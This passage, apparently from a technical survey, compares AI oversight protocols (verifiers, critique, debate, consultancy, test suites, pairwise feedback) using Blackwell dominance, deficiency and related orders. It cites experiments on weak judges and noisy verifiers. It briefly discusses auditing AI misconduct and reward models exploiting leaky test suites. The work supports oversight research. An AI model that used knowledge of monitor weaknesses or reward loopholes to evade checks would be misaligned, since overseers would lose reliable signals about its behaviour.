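Le Cam's randomisation theorem implies that, if losses lie between 0 and 1, P's Bayes risk exceeds Q's by at most the deficiency δ(P, Q) for every prior and decision problem. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) gives the exact version, in which the deficiency equals the largest gap over all such problems, so no smaller bound holds for all of them. The bound depends on the scale of the losses, because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies the gap by ten.

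One direction of the proof works as it did for exact garblings, with P's user imitating Q's signal and then following Q's rule. In each state, the distribution of the imitated signal is within δ(P, Q) of that of Q's signal in total variation, so the expected loss changes by at most δ(P, Q) if losses lie between 0 and 1. The other direction uses the minimax argument for Blackwell's theorem, but allows a fixed error.

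The weights in the calculation above identify the decision in which A does worst compared with C. In that decision, a quarter of answers are right and both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1. A's user can do no better than reject everything, for an expected loss of 0.25, while C's user has an expected loss of 0.1375, a gap of 0.1125. C does worst compared with A when about 70% of answers are right. C's user then has an expected loss of 0.296 and A's user 0.159.

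Most decisions have smaller gaps. The developer for whom a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection had expected losses of 0.50 with A and 0.30 with C at an even prior. Dividing by 4 to put these losses on the 0-to-1 scale gives a gap of 0.05.

Deficiency can also show that a failure of dominance matters little. In an earlier example with three states, A failed to dominate B only because B accepted planted errors with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50. The deficiency there is 0.005, so using A instead of B raises the expected loss by at most 0.5% of the worst loss.

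van Rooyen defines deficiency with a fixed prior, averaging the errors over the states instead of taking the worst one. At an even prior, A imitates C with an average error of 0.075, and C imitates A with an average error of 0.097. (The linear programme described earlier returns twice these values, because it counts each misplaced acceptance again as a missing rejection.) These figures limit the extra loss at that prior only. A developer who expects the share of right answers to change should use the worst-state version.

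Errors can add up along a chain of imitations. If P imitates Q within 0.05 and Q imitates R within 0.05, then P imitates R within 0.10 but may not do so within 0.05. A developer who treats protocols as equally good whenever the deficiency is below 0.05 can therefore end up with a much worse protocol after a series of replacements that each looked harmless.

### When a single error could be catastrophic

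Suppose releasing a wrong answer is a million times as bad as holding back a right one. Once the scaling is undone, a deficiency of 0.1125 guarantees only that A's user loses at most 112,500 more than C's, where 1 is the loss from holding back one right answer. This guarantee is far too pessimistic for this developer, who can hold back every answer for an expected loss of at most 1. The actual gap between A and C is below 0.45 at every prior. The guarantee is so loose because the theorem also covers decisions with no safe option.

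A tiny deficiency, on the other hand, may not be reassuring. Consider two verifiers that each pass 60% of right answers. The strict one never passes a wrong answer, and the leaky one passes one wrong answer in a thousand. The leaky verifier's deficiency relative to the strict one is just under 0.001. Suppose half of answers are right, and a developer loses 1,000,000 by releasing a wrong answer and 1 by withholding a right one. Releasing whatever the strict verifier passes gives an expected loss of 0.2 per answer. Doing the same with the leaky verifier gives an expected loss of about 500, so the leaky verifier is useless for this decision, and the developer would withhold every answer, for an expected loss of 0.5.

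Likelihood ratios explain the difference. A pass from the leaky verifier raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 600, but this developer needs odds of a million to one before releasing anything. When one error could be catastrophic, the strength of the best available evidence matters more than total variation. The deficiency would have to be at most one in a million to guarantee in general that a replacement adds no more loss than holding back one answer.

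Taking the worst state has the advantage that a state occurring once in ten thousand tasks counts as much as any other. A protocol therefore can't have a low deficiency if it imitates its rival well on ordinary errors but badly on rare, dangerous ones. An average over the prior would give almost no weight to those rare states.

### Considering fewer decisions

A developer who knows the prior and the losses exactly can choose between two protocols by comparing their expected losses. Partial knowledge is often enough. As noted earlier, for deciding whether to release an answer, C is at least as good as A whenever the ratio of the loss from a false acceptance to the loss from a false rejection, times the odds that an answer is wrong, is above 1.2. If the developer knows only that between 40% and 60% of answers are right and that a false acceptance is between 2 and 10 times as bad as a false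 rejection, the product lies between 1.3 and 15, so C is at least as good as A whatever the exact values are.

Another option is to keep every prior but allow only decisions whose states and actions have a natural order. Suppose the states are "right", "minor error" and "serious error", and the actions range from releasing an answer to reporting it. A decision problem is monotone if, whenever a more cautious action is better in one state, it is also better in every more serious state. The protocols' signals must also be ordered so that a higher signal always makes more serious states relatively more likely, which is called the monotone likelihood ratio property.

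Lehmann introduced an order for such cases in 1988. It matches each signal y from protocol Q, in each state θ, with the signal from P that has the same percentile in that state. P is at least as good as Q in this order if, for every y, the matching signal never falls as θ becomes more serious. In symbols, F_P⁻¹(F_Q(y | θ) | θ) must be non-decreasing in θ for every y, where F_P and F_Q are the cumulative distributions of the signals. (For discrete signals, random tie-breaking makes the distributions continuous.) Wang shows that this condition holds exactly when P is at least as good as Q in every monotone problem with actions on a single scale, provided that both protocols have the monotone likelihood ratio property and no signal rules out a state.

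For protocols that only accept or reject, the condition amounts to a simpler test. For each cut-off on the scale of seriousness, P's user needs a rule that accepts at least as often as Q in every state below the cut-off and at most as often in every state above it. The rule may differ between cut-offs, whereas a garbling has to match Q in all states at once.

Reusing the figures from the planted-error example shows what this gains:

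| State | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Minor error | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Serious error | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A does not dominate B in Blackwell's order. If the cut-off is between "right" and "minor error", flipping A's verdicts with probability 0.25 gives acceptance probabilities of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, which pass the test. If it is between "minor error" and "serious error", accepting 78.5% of what A accepts and 23.5% of what it rejects gives 0.73, 0.51 and 0.40, which also pass. A is therefore better than B for every monotone decision, and B is better only for decisions such as separating minor errors from both right answers and serious errors.

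Lehmann's order does not help compare A and C when the only states are "right" and "wrong". With two states, every choice between two actions is monotone once the actions are ordered suitably, and those choices determine Blackwell's order.

A developer can also keep both protocols and choose between them for each use. Suppose protocol D accepts 75% of right answers and 17.5% of wrong ones. Neither A nor C dominates D. But D's figures are the averages of A's and C's, so D is equivalent to tossing a coin to pick A or C without disclosing which one produced the verdict. For any decision, the better of A and C is at least as good as their average, and so at least as good as D. Wang proves the converse. If, for every decision, the better of two protocols is at least as good as a third, then some fixed lottery between the two, with the chosen protocol disclosed, dominates the third. The result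 assumes the developer knows the prior and losses before choosing.

### Comparing many independent verdicts

Repetition can turn an incomparable pair into a ranked one, as in the earlier comparison of a verifier that sometimes abstains with a 90% accurate judge. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found when this happens with two states. Their condition uses the Rényi divergences of a protocol, which for each t > 0 other than 1 are

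Rₜ = (1/(t − 1)) log Σₛ p(s | θ)ᵗ p(s | θ′)¹⁻ᵗ,

where θ is the true state and θ′ is the other one. Different values of t emphasise different parts of the evidence. As t approaches 1, Rₜ approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average strength of the evidence for the true state. As t grows without limit, Rₜ approaches the logarithm of the strongest likelihood ratio that any signal gives.

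The theorem applies to two protocols, P and Q, when both have bounded likelihood ratios and their strongest evidence for each state differs in strength. For such a pair, n independent signals from P dominate n from Q for every sufficiently large n exactly when P has the larger Rₜ for every t and for both choices of the true state.

The condition is necessary because each Rₜ ranks protocols in the same order as the expected payoff in one particular decision problem, and because divergences add over independent signals. If Q has the larger Rₜ for one signal, it also has the larger Rₜ for a thousand. Proving that the condition is sufficient requires estimating how fast the probabilities of unusual runs of evidence shrink.

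One of the paper's examples translates into a verifier that settles half the cases and returns "don't know" for the rest. If it is wrong in 0.5% of the cases it settles, it does not dominate a 90% accurate judge when the overseer collects one verdict from each, but it does when the overseer collects enough independent verdicts from each. If it is wrong in 2% of the cases it settles, neither dominates, however many verdicts the overseer collects.

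A and C fail the condition because neither has the strongest evidence in both directions, but unequal numbers of their verdicts can still be comparable. Requiring three independent acceptances from A lets through 72.9% of right answers and 2.7% of wrong ones, which is better than a single verdict from C on both counts. Requiring at least one acceptance in three independent verdicts from C lets through 93.6% of right answers and 14.3% of wrong ones, which is better than a single verdict from A on both counts.

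Mu and colleagues define a dominance ratio for such exchanges and prove that it equals the smallest ratio between the two protocols' Rényi divergences. For A and C it is about 0.44 in both directions, so in large samples, 2.3 independent verdicts from either protocol are enough to replace one from the other. A developer could therefore compare the protocols by price. If C's verdicts cost three times as much as A's, buying more of A's would be better for every decision.

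An older order, due to Moscarini and Smith, does rank A and C. It compares how well protocols do in a given decision problem with finitely many actions, once the number of verdicts is large enough for that problem. The ranking depends on an efficiency index, which is roughly the factor by which each extra verdict multiplies the chance of a mistake. The index is 0.783 for A and 0.786 for C, so A is eventually better. But for any fixed number of verdicts, C is still better for some decision. A developer with a very large loss from false acceptances might need an impractical number of verdicts before A's advantage appeared.

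Mu and colleagues also show that their condition determines whether extra information can make two protocols comparable. If P has the larger Rényi divergences, then combining each protocol with some third, independent source of evidence makes P's combination dominate Q's. An overseer who already has good independent checks may therefore be able to rank two protocols that can't be ranked on their own.

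### Liu's counterexample with three states

For three or more states, Mu and colleagues found conditions that dominance in large samples requires. They are comparisons like the Rényi ones, but with several likelihood ratios at once, together with a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence for every ordered pair of states. They conjectured that these conditions were also sufficient. Liu refuted the conjecture in September 2026 with the three-state pair from the previous section, which satisfies all the conditions. The full tables, with likelihood ratios relative to state 0, are:

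| Signal | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 1 ÷ state 0 | State 2 ÷ state 0 | Product of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, signal 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 8/5 | 16/25 |
| P, signal 2 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 8/5 | 2/5 | 16/25 |
| Q, signal 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 11/15 | 4/5 | 22/15 | 88/75 |
| Q, signal 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 4/15 | 6/5 | 8/15 | 16/25 |

If Q were a garbling of P, each pair of ratios for Q would be a weighted average of pairs for P. After n independent signals from P, the two ratios always multiply to (16/25)ⁿ, so all of P's pairs lie on one convex curve. Averaging two different pairs therefore gives a point strictly above the curve. But n repetitions of Q's signal 2 give a pair exactly on the curve, which can't be an average of different pairs and so would have to equal one of P's pairs.

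If m of P's n signals are signal 2, equality would require 4ᵐ = 3ⁿ. This is impossible for every n ≥ 1, because 3ⁿ is odd and greater than 1, while 4ᵐ is either 1 or even. So P never dominates Q, for any number of signals. Liu checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

*All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) also shows that the conjectured conditions are insufficient with three states. The paper uses an earlier theorem under which it is sufficient for P to be strictly ahead in a larger family of comparisons. Some of these compare the most extreme combinations of likelihood ratios, and Liu's pair ties in one of them. The largest value of p₀²/(p₁p₂), where pᵢ is a signal's probability in state i, is 25/16 for both P and Q. A slightly noisier version of Q would break the tie and should then lose to P in large samples. Measured tables are unlikely to tie exactly,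 so the counterexample matters more for the theory than for a developer with two real protocols.

For one signal, P's deficiency relative to Q is 1/30, the gap in the earlier decision about whether the state is 0. For 100 independent signals, dominance still fails, but the deficiency is below 0.004, because P's user can identify the state with an error rate below 0.4% in every state and then draw 100 imitation signals from the corresponding row of Q's table.

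Lehmann's order ranks P above Q after a single signal if the states are ordered 1, 0, 2. In that order, P gives signal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and Q gives it with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.73, so P separates the two end states better. Q is better only for decisions that separate the middle state from both ends. But in Liu's monitoring example the middle state is honest execution, so an overseer who wants to audit both kinds of misconduct needs the kind of decision that Lehmann's order excludes.

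### Are an overseer's repeated judgements independent?

All the results on repetition assume that the signals are independent given the state. If repeated verdicts from A and from C met this assumption, 20 verdicts from either protocol would be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones with an error rate below 0.2%, and the choice between the protocols would hardly matter.

Sampling a judge again on the same answer does not meet this condition, even if each sample uses fresh randomness. The state specifies only whether the answer is right, and A's table averages over many answers, some more misleading than others. Once a judge has accepted a wrong answer, that answer is more likely to be misleading, so the judge is more likely to accept it again.

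Suppose A's judge treats answers in three ways:

| Judge's behaviour on repeated samples | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Accepts half the time | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Never accepts | 0 | 0.5 |

The judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on a single verdict, so the table for one verdict is unchanged. But even with unlimited samples, the overseer learns only which row an answer belongs to, so the error rate at an even prior falls from 20% to 15% and no further. A run of acceptances, however long, never multiplies the odds that an answer is right by more than 8. A single acceptance from C multiplies them by 12, so no number of repeated verdicts from this judge dominates one verdict from C, whereas three were enough when errors were independent.

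The limit on how much repetition helps depends on how the judge's errors are distributed over answers, which the table for a single verdict doesn't show. Repetition can therefore help one judge much more than another with an identical table. An overseer can check this by having the judge rule twice on answers whose correctness is known. If A's errors were independent, the judge would accept 9% of wrong answers both times, but the judge in this example accepts 20% both times.

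## Which critique, debate and verifier protocols are ordered by their design?

So far, ranking two protocols has required the probabilities in both tables. An overseer can rank some pairs without measuring anything, because one protocol's judge sees everything the other judge sees, and more.

### Ordering by inclusion

Suppose one protocol shows the judge an answer and another shows the same answer followed by a critique. Discarding the critique is a garbling, so the protocol with the critique dominates the one without. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* lists this among the properties that any order of informativeness should have. The dominance holds even if the critique is useless, in which case the two protocols are equally informative.

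The same argument ranks several other pairs:

| More evidence | Less evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and critique | Answer alone | The model gives the same answer whether or not a critic will read it |
| Full debate | Its opening speeches | The debaters write the same openings whether or not rebuttals follow |
| Consultancy | Answer alone | The consultant gives the same answer whether or not it will have to defend it |
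| Transcript | The judge's verdict | The judge knows nothing about this answer beyond what is in the transcript |
| Results from two verifiers | The result from one of them | The model produces the same output in both cases |

It is enough for the messages to have the same probabilities in each state under both protocols, even if they don't match word for word. But a model that expects a critic may write a different answer, and debaters who expect rebuttals may save arguments for later, in which case the design alone no longer determines the order.

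Debate and consultancy are not ordered by their design, so ranking them requires measurement. A consultant defends its answer unopposed, while a debater does so after reading an objection, so deleting the critic's speeches from a debate doesn't leave a consultancy transcript.

An order that comes from inclusion also holds whatever else the overseer knows, which isn't true of Blackwell dominance in general. Suppose one verifier errs on a random 20% of answers, and another errs on exactly the answers that contain a table of figures, which are 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the overseer sees only the verdicts, the first verifier dominates the second. But an overseer who also sees the answers can reverse the second verifier's verdict whenever there is a table, and so will always be right.

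*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the exact condition for one signal to be more valuable than another regardless of the user's preferences and other information. Each realisation of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine what the other signal would have been. A signal that contains the other always meets this condition. *Information Hierarchies*, by the same economists, shows that whenever one experiment dominates another, the two can come from a pair of signals where one contains the other. Some larger collections of ranked experiments cannot be matched to signals in this way, so a ranking of many protocols need not correspond to one long transcript and its excerpts.

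### Do longer transcripts lead to better verdicts?

Inclusion ranks transcripts, but developers usually receive verdicts, and a judge can use extra evidence badly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came close to testing this directly. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem, and a critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The two then exchanged further speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could always see the full problem and the solution.

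The researchers compared full debate with three other formats: the solution alone, the solution with the critic's opening message, and consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic. They used the same solutions in every format, except in one of the consultancy comparisons. The solution alone, the solution with the critic's opening, and the full debate therefore form a chain in which each transcript contains the one before.

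The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The main score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for right answers with the corresponding score for wrong answers. F1 for right answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

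| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Critic's lead over the unaided judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 12 |
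| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 1 |

The last column, newly calculated from the published counts, is the critic's macro-F1, treating its "agree" or "disagree" as a verdict, minus the macro-F1 of a judge who sees only the solution. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly the better classifier. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that more familiar gap did not predict where debate would help. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers present the critic's lead as a well-supported hypothesis about when debate helps, rather than a law.

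Neither macro-F1 nor accuracy can establish that one protocol Blackwell-dominates another. Dividing the published error counts by the numbers of right and wrong solutions gives approximate verdict experiments. Each cell shows the share of right solutions the judge accepted, then the share of wrong solutions it accepted.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
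|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.61 | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 0.99, 0.49 | 1.00, 0.24 | 1.00, 0.22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.96, 0.70 | 0.99, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.95, 0.46 | 0.95, 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79, 0.32 | 0.84, 0.38 | 0.83, 0.32 | 0.88, 0.43 |

(Gemini's two consultancy runs did not always use the same solutions, so the table omits one of them. Qwen3-4B's consultancy run covered a larger set of problems.)

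By these point estimates, the verdict from full debate dominates the verdict from consultancy in the first three rows. Dominance is a stronger result than a gain in macro-F1, but it is less certain for the logic puzzles, where each figure for wrong solutions is based on fewer than 50 cases.

After reading the critic's opening, Opus 4.5 accepted 49% of wrong solutions, up from 40% unaided. It also accepted 99% of right solutions, up from 65%, which makes the verdict with the critic better for every decision. A developer who released a random 83% of the solutions Opus 4.5 accepted with the critic would release 40% of wrong solutions and 82% of right ones.

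Consultancy, by contrast, made the same judge's acceptances weaker evidence, multiplying the odds that a solution is right by 1.4 instead of 1.6, but made its rejections much stronger evidence. Neither protocol's verdict dominates the other's, even though the consultancy transcript contains everything in the shorter one. The drop from 1.6 to 1.4 could be chance, but the example shows that a verdict based on a whole transcript need not dominate a verdict based on part of it.

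### Where the benefit of debate came from

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. For Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from reject to accept and only 28 the other way. With rebuttals, the judge accepts more right solutions and more wrong ones, and neither the verdict with rebuttals nor the one without dominates the other. Rebuttals may matter more during training, where Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn partly made up for a weaker judge.

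Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must also check the critic's claims. They had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the rate was 78% to 100% in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, it fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in full debate, and from 67% with the solution alone to 16% with the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53% and from 61% to 25% in the same comparisons.

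Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In one, the proposer's code should have rejected certain impossible inputs but used too low a threshold. The judge accepted the code when unaided. After the critic explained the correct threshold, the judge rederived it and found an input on which the code failed. In the other, the critic correctly pointed out that the code failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table showing a special case for n = 0 that the code didn't contain, and accepted the wrong solution with 99% confidence.

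Later figures make the role of checking less clear. The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that even for Qwen3.5-35B, one of the judges that supposedly checked almost everything, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. It concludes that much of the time judges were probably accepting a better classifier's answers without checking them. Problems that mislead the critic are also harder, which would lower the judge's recall even if it did check. No human checked the reviews by Claude Opus, so the evidence that the critic is the better classifier is stronger than the evidence about checking.

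In principle, a critic less accurate than the judge can still help if it makes different mistakes. But the judge and critic in each pairing came from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes. An experiment with critics from other families would show whether a critic must be more accurate than the judge to help.

Elasky and colleagues also kept the programming transcripts fixed and changed only the judge. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model cut the gain from debate over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt cut it to 7.3, and making both changes left a gain of 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Debate scores barely changed, while scores without a critic rose. The size of the gain therefore reflects the judge's unaided ability as much as the debate.

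A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in balanced proportions, so debate might look better only because it makes judges less agreeable. The researchers recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A judge that ignores the evidence scores 50% on this measure, however often it accepts. Debate still scored 13 to 14 points higher than consultancy in the three successful pairings.

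The updated post adds three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. For gpt-oss, though, macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 with the solution alone. Debate's advantage over consultancy there came from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defence. In an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and answers alone matched or beat both. A test of what a critic adds should therefore include the answer alone as a baseline, as well as consultancy.

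### Verifiers as noisy channels

A verifier that returns a pass or a fail has two error rates. Let f be the probability of a false pass, when the output is wrong, and m the probability of a false fail, when it is right. The ROC test then reduces to two inequalities. If both verifiers are better than chance, the first dominates the second exactly when

(1 − m₁)/f₁ ≥ (1 − m₂)/f₂ and (1 − f₁)/m₁ ≥ (1 − f₂)/m₂.

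The first inequality requires a pass from the first verifier to be at least as strong evidence as a pass from the second, and the other requires the same of a fail. Lower error rates of both kinds are sufficient for dominance but not necessary.

Adding random noise to a verifier's verdicts always produces a garbling. If the noise keeps a pass with probability x and turns a fail into a pass with probability y, the size of the difference between the pass rates for right and wrong outputs is multiplied by |x − y|, which is at most 1. This difference, called Youden's J, is 0.60 for protocol A and 0.55 for protocol C.

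Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why J matters in training. They studied reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and the verifier's passes are the rewards. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If p is the share of attempts that are wrong, their simplified model gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

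where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Wrong attempts die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. As long as J stays positive, noise changes only the speed of learning, and experiments with artificial noise on Python problems showed the predicted switch at J = 0.

In this model, a verifier that dominates another also trains at least as fast, provided both have positive J. This is because (J/σ)² p(1 − p) is the squared correlation between the verdict and the truth, which measures how much the verdict reduces the squared error of a forecast, and forecasting is one of the decision problems that Blackwell's theorem covers.

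Protocols A and C again have no fixed order. When 90% of attempts are wrong, J/σ is 1.25 for A and 1.79 for C, so C trains faster. When 10% are wrong, J/σ is 1.64 for A and 1.10 for C, so A trains faster. The two are equal when about 56% are wrong. A developer might therefore prefer C for problems the model usually fails and A for those it usually solves.

Choosing among several candidate answers is a simpler example. *T1* (2025) proves that when a generator is right half the time and there are at least two candidates, a less noisy verifier makes picking a correct one more likely. If the verdicts on different candidates are independent, Blackwell's theorem extends this to generators of any accuracy, because picking a candidate that passed is the best use of the verdicts.

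### When does adding tests give a better verifier?

Test suites seem to be a case of inclusion. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses a ladder of seven verifiers for code. The first accepts everything, the next three reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the last three use public tests, private tests and both sets. If correct programs always pass, using both sets dominates using either one, because adding tests can only reduce false passes.

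This no longer follows if a test sometimes fails a right program. Suppose one suite passes 98% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, and adding tests lowers these figures to 95% and 10%. A pass is now stronger evidence that the program is right, but a fail is weaker evidence that it is wrong, so neither verifier dominates the other. The overseer can avoid the problem by recording the two suites' results separately, because the pair of results dominates both each single result and the combined pass or fail.

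A test suite may not contain a smaller one, even if it has many more tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or extra tests (about 105 per task). The two sets shared no tests on 313 of the collection's 378 tasks, so inclusion doesn't rank them. A wrong program that passed the original tests passed them every time.

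The original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the false passes that Zhang audited in the main experiment were for programs with real bugs. After 400 training steps, however, models trained on the extra tests were only 0.2 points better on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether larger models, or models trained for longer, would exploit the gaps in the original tests.

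In other experiments, researchers controlled the noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly reversed test results while training Qwen3 8B to write code. Average performance stayed within 1 point of training without noise at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, although these differences were smaller than the uncertainty. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above.

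The pattern of noise also seemed to matter. At a 10% noise rate, reversing the results for a whole group of attempts at once gave a final score of 0.883, while reversing each test result separately gave 0.852. The expected reward for a single attempt is the same in both cases, but training compares attempts within a group, so the relevant experiment is the joint table for all the verdicts in the group. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

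### How the choice of states changes the ranking

All these verifier comparisons use two states, right and wrong. An overseer who also cares about reasoning needs at least three. Consider an answer checker that is never mistaken about the final answer and a critic that is never mistaken about the reasoning. Assume a wrong answer always comes from flawed reasoning.

| State | Answer checker | Critic of reasoning |
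|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | Pass | No flaw |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | Pass | Flaw |
| Wrong answer | Fail | Flaw |

Neither tool dominates the other, because no garbling can separate states that produce the same signal. The checker gives the same signal in the first two states, which the critic separates, and the critic gives the same signal in the last two, which the checker separates. The deficiency is 0.5 in both directions. When the checker reports a pass, for example, the best way to imitate the critic is to toss a coin between "flaw" and "no flaw". Running both tools reveals the state, and the pair dominates each tool because it includes that tool's signal.

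Merging two of the states produces a ranking, but which tool ranks first depends on which two are merged. Suppose 50% of outputs have sound reasoning and a right answer, 20% have flawed reasoning and a right answer, and 30% have a wrong answer.

| Declared states | Checker passes | Critic finds no flaw | Dominant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong answer | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0 | Checker |
| Sound reasoning, flawed reasoning | 1, 0.40 | 1, 0 | Critic |

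The merged tables also depend on the mix of outputs. If the shares changed to 30%, 40% and 30%, the critic's 0.71 would fall to 0.43 and the checker's 0.40 would rise to 0.57, even though neither tool had changed. A two-state table measured before training may therefore no longer apply afterwards, though the three-state table would still be correct.

Models reach right answers through flawed reasoning often enough to have affected the debate experiments. In one pilot debate on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that the final number was correct but the critic had accepted an unproved claim on which the whole solution depended. They initially left mathematics out of the study for this reason. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that models also reached correct answers through nonsensical steps on recent olympiad problems, whose answers they are less likely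 to have memorised. A critic who objects to the reasoning in such a solution is right, but scoring by the final answer counts the objection as an error.

Wrong answers may also have to be split into finer states. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using verifiers with systematic errors, which are errors that depend on the particular output. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. Another accepted near misses on only one side, so it passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training and just as many right ones. The one-sided verifier dominates the other if the only states are "right" and "wrong", but training with it produced worse models.

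The ranking disappears if the states are "right", "too high" and "too low". Suppose the two-sided verifier passes 20% of high answers and 20% of low ones, while the one-sided verifier passes 20% of high answers and no low ones. Someone using the one-sided verifier's results to imitate the two-sided verifier would have to keep every pass to match it on right answers, and could not turn any fails into passes without passing more than 20% of the high ones. They would therefore pass no low answers, so neither verifier dominates. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed models towards consistent over- or underestimates, an error that cannot be seen in the two-state table.

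## Do pairwise comparisons tell an overseer less than scores?

In the comparisons so far, the overseer wanted to know whether an answer was right. A developer who trains a chatbot on people's preferences instead wants to learn the evaluator's reward function, which assigns each possible output a number for how good the evaluator thinks it is. This function is now the state. Evaluators can score outputs one at a time, perhaps with a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached), or say which of two outputs is better. Developers use both kinds of feedback, and *MatrixReward* (2026) describes the choice between them as consequential.

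Scores don't necessarily tell the developer more than comparisons, even though a score can take many values and a comparison only two. They would if people compared two outputs by scoring each one and reporting which scored higher, but people often compare outputs in other ways.

### Noisy choices and noisy scores

The usual model of a noisy choice comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If the two outputs have rewards r₁ and r₂, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

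1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The evaluator picks the first output half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3. The older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution's curve instead. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes the evaluator in that model as adding normally distributed noise to the true difference in reward and reporting the sign of the result.

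Suppose an evaluator scores each output as its true reward plus some noise and chooses the output with the higher score. Anyone who has both scores can work out the choice. The choice is therefore a garbling of the scores, and the pair of scores dominates it. Similarly, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric labels for two responses determine which one is preferred, but a preference doesn't reveal which criteria either response met.

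For example, suppose the first output is either better by 1 or worse by 1, with equal probability, and each score has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The choice is right 76% of the time, and so is someone who sees the scores and picks the higher one. The scores are more useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Say a developer loses 4 by switching to the first output when it is worse, and 1 by not switching when it is better. Switching then makes sense only if the odds that the first output is better are at least 4 to 1. A choice in its favour raises the odds to only 3.2 to 1, so a developer who sees only the choice never switches and has an expected loss of 0.50. A developer who sees the scores can switch when the first output leads by at least 1.4 points, which reduces the expected loss to 0.40.

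### When people compare better than they score

In seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues tested whether people's comparisons are like this. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each item a number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which item's number was higher.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when ordering by score | Median time, comparing and scoring |
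|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s, 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s, 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s, 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s, 185 s |

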